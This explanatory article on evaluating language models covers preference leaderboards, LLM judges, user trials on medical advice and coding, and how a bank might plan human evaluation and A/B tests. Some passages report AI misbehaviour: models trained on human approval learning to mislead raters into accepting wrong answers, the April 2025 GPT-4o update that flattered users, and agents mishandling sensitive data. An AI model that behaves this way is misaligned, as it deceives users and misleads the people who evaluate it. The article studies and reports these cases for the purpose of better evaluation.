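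Errors in the grades probably make voters look less interested in accuracy than they are. If the judge gives a correct answer a 6, and voters rightly prefer it to an answer with a 10, the analysis counts this as a vote against accuracy. Better grades might therefore raise the 57% and so make the trade-off between length and small errors less favourable to length. The two judges could also make the same mistakes, which a comparison between them would not reveal. Grades from human experts with time to check the facts would be a stronger test.

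### Voters with different tastes

Users vary widely around the average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give no weight to accuracy as the judge measures it, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% is not a firm figure, because a version of the model that allowed negative weights fitted the data equally well and implied that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. Errors in the grades may account for part of either figure.

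Tables divide people more clearly. On average, a table raises an answer's utility by 0.16, enough to win 54% of the time. But the estimated standard deviation between users is 0.78. If tastes follow a normal distribution, the share of people who would rather not have the table is the share of the distribution below zero:

Φ(−0.16 / 0.78) = 42%.

Only 9% prefer shorter answers, but 46% dislike emojis, so a style that wins a small majority on a leaderboard can annoy nearly half of a company's customers.

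The researchers also simulated what a service could gain by taking tastes into account. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and used their estimates to predict which answer each simulated user would like. The baseline was to always use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average. Choosing the best answer for the average user won 54% of comparisons with Gemini's answers, while choosing for each user's tastes won 65%. The models behind the personalised choices had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini.

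Personalising answers did not require changing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68% of comparisons on a smaller set of prompts when it was told about a user's tastes, such as a preference for tables or brief answers. These percentages are predictions from old votes, since no real users judged the personalised answers. They suggest that instructions can easily change some of the qualities voters reward in an answer. If so, a model's place on a preference leaderboard may be a poor reason to choose it for a service that sets its own style.

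### What users want from a data analysis

Most Arena votes concern answers that people can read in a few minutes. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer work. Users of its website upload a dataset and a request, and two unnamed models each produce a complete analysis with a written report, averaging 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

Users could also tick reasons for their choice. In the 1,751 votes with a reason, users ticked "More complete" in 61%, "More accurate" in 48%, "Better charts" in 32% and "Faster" in only 11%. A tick for accuracy shows that users believed the analysis was more accurate, whether or not they checked it.

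The researchers then tested which measurable features went with winning, using a method much like style control. With all nine features in the formula, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.58 for tables and 1.59 for running time. Page and word counts had no clear effect of their own. Users presumably don't enjoy waiting, so the result for running time probably reflects the extra work a model does in that time.

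Three LLM judges compared 500 of the same pairs. Each agreed with the user on 66% or 67% of them, where guessing would give 50%. Some disagreement is normal, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a different task. But the disagreements also followed a pattern, with users choosing the report with more figures 70% of the time and the judges 57%. The judges more often favoured analyses in which the model had run more tools, and stressed validation and statistical support in their explanations.

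Users and judges differed most on 37 pairs in which, according to the judges, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, but users chose it in only 41%. In one pair, a user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other. Two judges explained that the report they chose handled incomplete observations properly and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

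This is weak evidence that good charts distract people from errors. The judges, rather than an independent expert, decided which report was more correct, so it is not surprising that they usually voted for it. The users' 41% is 15 of 37 pairs, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 56%, so users may have had no overall preference for the better charts. They may also have known things about their own data that the judges did not.

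Replacing the users with LLM judges would have changed the leaderboard. The judges' rankings of the 12 models had correlations of 0.46, 0.54 and 0.64 with the users' ranking on the same pairs. A company that uses an LLM judge to predict what its analysts will like should therefore first compare the judge's preferences with the analysts' on its own reports.

### Votes on answers that people cannot check

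People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how convincing it seems. Graduate students who looked up facts chose GPT-4 Turbo over a weaker model more often than Arena's visitors had. Two older experiments show how much an answer's apparent quality can differ from its correctness.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on answers from ChatGPT. Paid raters judged these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmark tasks that the training examples barely covered, the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT. They had learned to imitate its confident, well-organised style much better than its factual accuracy.

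*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined models trained to win human approval. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but participants accepted wrong answers more often than before it, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. A year later, training on approval also went wrong in a real product, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

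The models in both experiments are now very old. RSI Arena offers a newer but less direct test. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same base model and six days to turn it into a chat model. People then voted on the results, and each agent was given the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After the adjustment for style, eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's chat model. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, while benchmark scores hardly changed.

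The models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks, and the correlation between the two gains was −0.19. With ten models, the approximate 95% interval is about −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. One model's score on a test of willingness to help with harmful requests also rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Unlike Wen and colleagues' experiment, this one did not measure whether voters believed false answers, but it does show that a team can improve what people think of a model without improving what the benchmarks measure.

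In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had raters compare deliberately flawed, machine-generated answers. The raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) used software to score answers to questions that need a long explanation on nine qualities, then tested which qualities predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while factual accuracy had a moderate influence. The software may measure coherence more reliably than accuracy, so accuracy could matter more than the result suggests.

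These studies suggest that votes reflect accuracy, especially when an error is obvious or serious. Votes are much weaker evidence of accuracy when the answer is long, the subject is unfamiliar and the voter has no time to look anything up. Few of the bank's customers will notice that a reply quotes last year's fee, though they can easily notice that it is rude or ignores their question.

### Differences between groups of raters

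Arena's visitors choose to take part, and nobody knows how well they represent the public. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited a more balanced group for the HUMAINE study, which they report in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They paid 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. The participants belonged to 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then compared them on four qualities and overall. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company they used to recruit participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter.

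Petrova and colleagues weighted the results to match census data. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons among younger people and 45% among older people. In a sample with equal numbers of both, its average is 52.5%. If the population has two older people for every younger one, the weighted average is (60 + 2 × 45) / 3, or 50%. The researchers did the same with the models' strength scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 96% probability of being the best of the 28 models by this measure. At the time, it ranked only 13th on HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. Lower in the ranking, the order depended on the judges, most of all on their age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those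 over 55. Between the same age groups in the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

Some of this movement must be noise, because many models had nearly the same score, so a small change can move a model several places. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. Those comparisons alone would leave an uncertainty of about 50 to 60 points either way on Arena's scale, although the researchers' method reduces it by also using the results for everyone else. But noise should affect ethnic and political groups too, so the larger shifts between age groups probably reflect a real difference.

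The results depended on what people were asked as well as who they were. Only 10% of participants declared a tie when asked for the overall winner, but 65% did when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. The models may have been equally safe, or an ordinary conversation may reveal too little to judge. Either way, an overall preference in such a study mostly doesn't measure safety. Petrova and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues' finding that human feedback underweights factual errors and is biased by how assertive an answer sounds.

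### Does every user have a different ranking?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) make a much stronger claim about differences between users. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall ranking was just 0.04. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

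These users each cast too few votes to support that. They asked 59 questions on average, and each vote compares two models, so with 20 models, a typical model appeared in about six of a user's battles. Even if all users had the same tastes, rankings based on six battles per model would differ a lot by chance.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Near an even match, a score based on n battles has a standard error of about 347/√n points. If σ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, the expected correlation between a user's measured scores and the true ones is

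σ / √(σ² + 347² / n).

The table assumes that all users agree completely, and shows the result for two plausible values of σ.

| Votes by the user | Battles per model | Expected correlation, σ = 100 points | Expected correlation, σ = 150 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 59 (the average) | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 380 (the maximum) | 38 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

These figures are rough because the formula treats the strength of each model's opponents as known and works poorly when there are very few battles. Both problems make the expected correlations too high, so a correlation of around 0.5 would not be surprising even among people with identical tastes.

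Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models with Elo, a method from chess that updates scores after every vote. On the same votes, Elo gave an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. Noise alone could produce a similar correlation, so most of the apparent disagreement may not be real.

The 0.04 still needs explaining, because it is lower than noise alone should make it. The researchers suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages away. However, each user's Elo scores start out equal and depend only on that user's votes, so averaging cannot create agreement with other people that is not in the votes. More likely, Bradley–Terry is unreliable with so little data. If a model has won all or lost all of its few battles, no finite score fits best, and the score it gets depends on details of the software. This would add a lot of noise to the rankings,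 though it is hard to say whether it explains the whole difference.

The statistical tests in the paper do not resolve this. Its 95% interval for the average correlation runs from −0.01 to 0.10, but this reflects only the uncertainty from having 115 users. Adding users with equally few votes would narrow the interval around the same low value. The paper also reports that a user's topics and writing style help predict that user's ranking, with an error 12% lower than that of a simple average for Bradley–Terry and 35% lower for Elo. But the researchers chose their prediction models by the error on the same 18 users they used to measure the improvement, so these figures are probably too favourable.

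A better test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If users have stable personal tastes, the two rankings should match each other more closely than either matches a ranking from an equally large sample of other people's votes. The main text of the paper reports no such check. Measuring a personal ranking of 20 models precisely would also take far more votes. With σ = 100, a correlation of 0.9 with the user's true scores requires about 51 battles per model, or about 510 votes, and none of the 115 users cast nearly that many.

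Fradkin and colleagues' approach needs fewer votes because it estimates how much a user likes length, tables or links instead of rating every model separately. In their simulation, 40 choices gave 58% of the gain from knowing a user's tastes fully. Its weak point is the assumption that tastes stay the same from one question to the next. Their data do not track individual users for long enough to test this, so a person who wanted a table on Monday and a single sentence on Tuesday would look the same in the estimates as two people with different tastes.

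## What people achieve with a model compared with its score alone

Benchmark scores and votes don't measure what people achieve with a model's help. For a single task, evaluators can measure how often the model succeeds alone, how often people succeed when they use it, and how good those people think the help was. To tell whether the model helped, evaluators also need to know how often people succeed without it.

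In the earlier example of 50 bank customers disputing a payment with the assistant, 31 disputes were correct and 44 customers rated the assistant 6 or 7. Suppose the same model handles 47 of the 50 disputes correctly when it receives all the facts in one message, and 33 of 50 other customers succeed with the bank's ordinary web form. The model's own score (94%) and the share of customers giving it a 6 or 7 (88%) are then excellent, but customers do no better with the assistant (62%) than with the form (66%).

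### Medical advice

A large experiment on medical advice had a similar result. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

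The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, for 600 responses per group.

When the models received the full scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people using a model had. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did.

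The models alone were less accurate at choosing a course of action, with 56.3% correct on average. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, and none of the three groups with a model differed significantly from the control group. GPT-4o alone was 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 on this question, but its users had no clear advantage.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the names of conditions, which makes it possible to see roughly where the models' knowledge went missing.

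| Model | Names a relevant condition alone | Mentions one in the conversation | User names one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o and Llama 3, about 30 points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition and about 30 more afterwards. With Command R+, most of the loss came after that mention.

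Part of the early loss came from incomplete descriptions. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant given the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also gave bad advice. One recommended calling part of an American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another case, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, so emergency care was the right advice. Only one of the two users mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, so an incomplete description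 may have contributed here too, although the researchers treat the case as an example of inconsistency.

Users then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

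Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions. The other two models had no such effect.

### Could a cheaper test have predicted the result?

Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for human participants. The first was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of 60%, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

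Some of the mismatch must be noise, because only six of the questions were about tinnitus and only ten were about bleeding around the brain. The comparison is also between topics rather than models, and three models were too few to establish whether a model with a better overall exam score generally helps people more.

For the second substitute, GPT-4o played the patient, under instructions to use simple language and show no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, nearly twice the rate of real people. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 6 to 10 points better at choosing what to do.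 How well simulated patients named conditions in a scenario had no relationship to how well real people did.

In benchmarks such as τ-Banking, a language model plays the customer. An assistant could score well with a simulated customer who states the problem clearly and then do worse with real customers, which is a reason for caution about these benchmarks.

The medical experiment has its own limits. Its participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less coherently. Naming a condition also matters less than going to the right place for help, and the models did not make participants worse at choosing where to go. The researchers collected the data in the autumn of 2024, so the models are now very old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether real users would do better.

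A rough calculation shows why the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users named one. So at most 53% (34.5/65.7) of the people who received a relevant suggestion used it. If a new model always mentioned a relevant condition but users were no better at recognising it, at most 53% would succeed, not far above the control group's rate of about 47%. To help much more, the new model would also have to communicate better, for instance by asking about missing symptoms and making fewer wrong suggestions.

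### Test questions turned into conversations

Exam questions and medical scenarios differ in both content and form. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) removed this difference by giving the same questions to the model alone and to people using the model. They selected 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU and paid people to answer them with a chatbot's help, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants could ask it anything, but had to send at least one message per question.

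The usual test, in which the model answers with only a letter, was a poor predictor of how accurately people would answer when using the model. Test scores differed from people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across the subjects and models. The average difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words.

When both models answered in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. The gap was only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 among those who first tried each question themselves. It narrowed partly because people using GPT-4o often did worse than the model alone. They were less accurate than it on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. People using Llama were less accurate than the model on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%, partly because they sometimes noticed its mistakes.

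Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, with the user entering the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that its users got wrong. The model had given the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

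Most of these failures therefore happened before the user had a correct answer, whereas many of the medical participants failed after receiving a relevant suggestion. The difference makes sense, since copying the answer to a multiple-choice question is easier than choosing between several possible illnesses.

How much people gained depended on how much they already knew. Among participants who tried each question first, the chatbot's help corrected 54% of wrong answers and spoiled 10% of right ones. If someone answers a share a of the questions correctly without help, these rates imply an accuracy with help of

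0.90a + 0.54(1 − a).

Someone who gets 30% right alone would reach 65% with the chatbot, and someone who gets 60% right would reach 76%, but someone who gets 90% right would fall to 86%. The chatbot would make no difference to someone who gets 84% right alone (0.54/0.64). The true figure will differ between groups, because these rates are averages over two models and all the questions, and experts may be better at ignoring bad advice. Better models should also spoil fewer correct answers. Still, the formula shows how a chatbot can help most people but not those who already do the task well.

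### A trained user simulator

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, Chang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants. The simulator receives a question and writes the first message to the chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or chooses an answer. They trained it on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table compares the simulator's accuracy on individual questions with that of real users.

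| Method | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: average error | Llama: correlation | Llama: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering in its own words | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| An existing simulator, IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| New simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| New simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

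Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training raised the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama.

The gain looks smaller when compared with the first row, where the model is given the question directly. For Llama, this method predicted users' accuracy nearly as well as the trained simulator did, and better than either untrained simulator. Simulated conversations therefore don't predict users' accuracy better just by being more realistic than test questions.

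The test also used the same subjects and the same two chatbots as the training data, so it does not show whether the simulator would work for a newer model or a different kind of task. A bank that wanted to use a simulator would first need real conversations with its own customers to train it, and then more of those conversations to check its predictions.

### Developers who felt faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people doing their own work, whereas the participants in the two experiments above worked on somebody else's problem. The researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of these tasks a simulated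 coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it (confidence interval 102 to 139). Before starting, they expected AI to cut the 100 minutes to 76 on average, and after the study they believed it had cut them to 80. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, at 61 minutes for economists and 62 for machine-learning researchers.

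The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. They could ignore the AI when they did not expect it to help, so overconfidence in it is a likely cause of the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.

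AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. This fits the pattern in ChatBench, where people who already knew most of the answers had the least to gain. The researchers who studied the developers warn against applying the result to other settings, and think AI could well have sped up work on small or unfamiliar projects even in early 2025.

### METR's later evidence

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, that covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% (interval: 38% reduction to 9% increase). For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4% (interval: 15% reduction to 9% increase).

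METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Developers' choices about which tasks to submit can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 27%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure 5%. Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers more selective. Some also worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. METR concluded from the trial, interviews and surveys that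 AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but that its data provided little evidence of how much.

Surveys do not require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Questions about the value of the work produced lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

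METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The researchers also examined the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They could see the finished work of only two, and judged both people's claims to be exaggerated.

Counting output has a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this means for research. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding, a standard economic formula gives an overall increase of

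M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8,

assuming that coding took up half their time and AI did not help with the rest. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, M falls to 4.4 and the overall increase to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR then looked at results inside Anthropic, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot check much of this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of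 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

The most direct evidence that a better model helps its users more comes from a pilot experiment. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing two models avoids asking people to work without one, but the experiment covers only one task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

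### When a better score reaches users

Between a model's answer and a customer's success, there are several points at which things can go wrong. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers tell the assistant everything it needs to know, the model then gives the right advice 90% of the time, and 75% of customers follow it. Leaving aside customers who would have managed anyway, the share who succeed is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 54%.

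A new model that gives the right advice 99% of the time would raise this share to 59%. A nine-point gain on a benchmark with complete questions would thus become a gain of about five points for customers. If the old model instead asked better questions, so that 90% of customers supplied the necessary details, the share would rise to 61%.

A benchmark gain should reach users almost in full when they can hand over the whole task and easily check the result. METR's pilot came close to these conditions, because participants could run the program and see how long it took. Users are more likely to get only part of the gain when other work limits the result. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed data from 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but that software output did not rise to match. Code review was the bottleneck with AI agents. Reviews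 took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Tests that check only part of the job can also overstate the gain. According to METR's *Notes*, about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests would not have been good enough for the projects' maintainers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly reports that Epoch AI tried six current models on tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Such models can still save a lot of time, but somebody has to find and fix their mistakes.

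A model with a higher score is likely to help users little if they already do the task well or cannot recognise good advice. For the bank, a better model will therefore probably help most with jobs that the assistant can finish by itself, such as cancelling a lost card. It will help less when customers have to describe a complicated problem and choose between several solutions.

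## When a service needs human evaluation, and which kind

The bank could pick the model with the best benchmark scores and still end up with a poor assistant, because the assistant also depends on the written instructions, documents, tools and app that the bank adds. A program can test some of these additions cheaply and well. Others require human judgement, and the bank has to decide whether to ask customers, paid raters or its own specialists.

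### What a score for the model leaves out

A benchmark of the underlying model usually covers none of these parts of the service:

| Part of the service | What could go wrong at the bank | How the bank could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A rule against financial advice makes the assistant refuse to explain an overdraft | Rerun a fixed set of questions after each change, and have staff read the refusals |
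| Data sources | The search function finds last year's price list | A program compares quoted fees with the current list |
| Tools | The assistant confirms a cancellation that failed | A program checks the database |
| Interface | Customers overlook the button that submits a dispute | Staff watch customers use the app |
| Users | Customers leave out the date of a payment or misread the reply | Real customers attempt a task, and a program checks the result |
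| Rules of conduct | The assistant tells a customer's spouse the account balance | The bank plants test cases, and staff who know the policy review the doubtful ones |

Two services built on the same model can differ a lot. Arena tested 21 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives a coding model its tools and runs its commands. The choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

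Rules of conduct need their own tests because an assistant can finish a task but break a rule along the way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer support and office work, without trying to trick them. The institutes checked, among other things, whether each agent recognised sensitive data, considered who would receive it and followed the stated policy. None of the agents was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Language models played the users and graded the results, so a company can test for such failures before involving customers.

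### When automatic tests are enough

An automatic test is enough if the bank can write down the right result in advance and a program can compare the actual result with it. For example, a program can check that the lost card is marked as cancelled, that the quoted fee matches the price list, and that the assistant did not show a balance before the customer passed the identity check. Such tests are also the best way to find out whether a small change has broken something, since the bank can rerun hundreds of old cases overnight.

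People are a poor choice for finding rare failures. Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's data in one conversation out of 10,000. An employee who reads 500 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing no such case. When n conversations contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 500 conversations that is 0.6%, or 60 times the true rate. A program that searches every conversation for other customers' account numbers would do much better.

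The bank needs human evaluation when nobody can state the right answer beforehand. A reply to a customer whose husband has just died should be kind as well as accurate, and there is no list of kind replies to compare it with. The bank also needs real customers when success depends on what they type and what they do next, as in the medical-advice trial, where people using the models did much worse than the models alone. For work such as a mortgage recommendation, the bank has to ask specialists, because the standard exists mainly in their judgement.

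An LLM judge can do some of this work, but only after the bank has compared the judge's verdicts with people's. Arena found that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If the bank's assistant and its judge use the same model, the judge may miss the faults that customers dislike.

Changes to an assistant's general manner also need human evaluation. A team can only write tests for failures it has thought of, and a new tone can go wrong in ways nobody expected.

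### Five sources of human judgement

| Source | What the company collects | Who or what is missing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Thumbs up or down, grades, complaints | Users who never click, and mistakes that users do not notice | Very little per rating |
| Usage | Visits, messages, returning users, abandoned conversations | People's reasons, and users who have already left | Mostly analysis |
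| A/B test | Ratings, usage or results for two random groups | Effects that come later or that nobody measures | Many users, some of whom get the worse version |
| Paid raters | Grades or choices, often with reasons | A real customer's problem, and often knowledge of the subject | Wages, instructions and quality checks |
| Domain experts | Verdicts on correctness and professional quality | The ordinary user's view, and large samples | The most per judgement |

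The cost of human evaluation varies widely. A paid rater who spends two minutes on each of 300 replies works for 10 hours. A specialist who needs 15 minutes per reply to look up the account and the policy works for 75 hours, at a higher wage.

User ratings cost almost nothing and concern real problems, but the people who click are not a random sample. Suppose 80% of the bank's customers are satisfied. Of these, 7% click thumbs up, while 12% of the dissatisfied customers click thumbs down. The approval rate is then

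(0.80 × 0.07) / (0.80 × 0.07 + 0.20 × 0.12) = 0.056 / 0.080 = 70%,

which is 10 points below the share of satisfied customers. Now suppose a new version of the assistant ends each chat with a warm thank-you, and the share of satisfied customers who click rises from 7% to 7.7%. Approval goes up to 72% although no additional customer is satisfied. The bank could notice this by also comparing how many customers rated each version at all.

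### How many ratings an A/B test needs

An A/B test randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a service and compares the results. Apart from the version, the two groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the version. The bank still has to decide how many ratings to collect.

Suppose approval is 70% and the bank wants to detect a rise to 72%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, which gives the factor 1.96, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, which gives 0.84. The number of ratings for each version is

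n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
= 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2016) / 0.0004,

or about 8,080. The two versions together need some 16,200 ratings. In the example above only 8% of customers rate the assistant, so about 101,000 customers would have to use each version.

| Rise in approval | Ratings per version | Customers per version, if 8% give a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 71% | 32,600 | 408,000 |
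| 70% to 72% | 8,080 | 101,000 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 15,600 |
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 3,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many ratings. A company with 500 million users can detect tiny improvements, but a small bank may be able to detect only large ones.

The formula applies when each customer gives one rating. If customers give m ratings each, and two ratings from the same customer have a correlation of ρ, the bank has to multiply the number of ratings the formula gives by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five ratings each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the bank needs about 17,800 ratings per version, from 3,550 customers. It should also assign versions by customer instead of by message, because a customer who switches between versions during a conversation cannot sensibly rate either.

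Results that the bank can record for everyone often require fewer customers than ratings do. Suppose 10% of customers phone the bank within a week of using the assistant, and the bank wants to detect a fall to 9%. By the same formula, it needs about 13,500 customers per version, compared with 101,000 for the two-point rise in approval. This measure also includes the customers who never click on anything. However, some customers will give up instead of phoning, and the measure won't count those failures.

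### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a large A/B test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Besides flattering users, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

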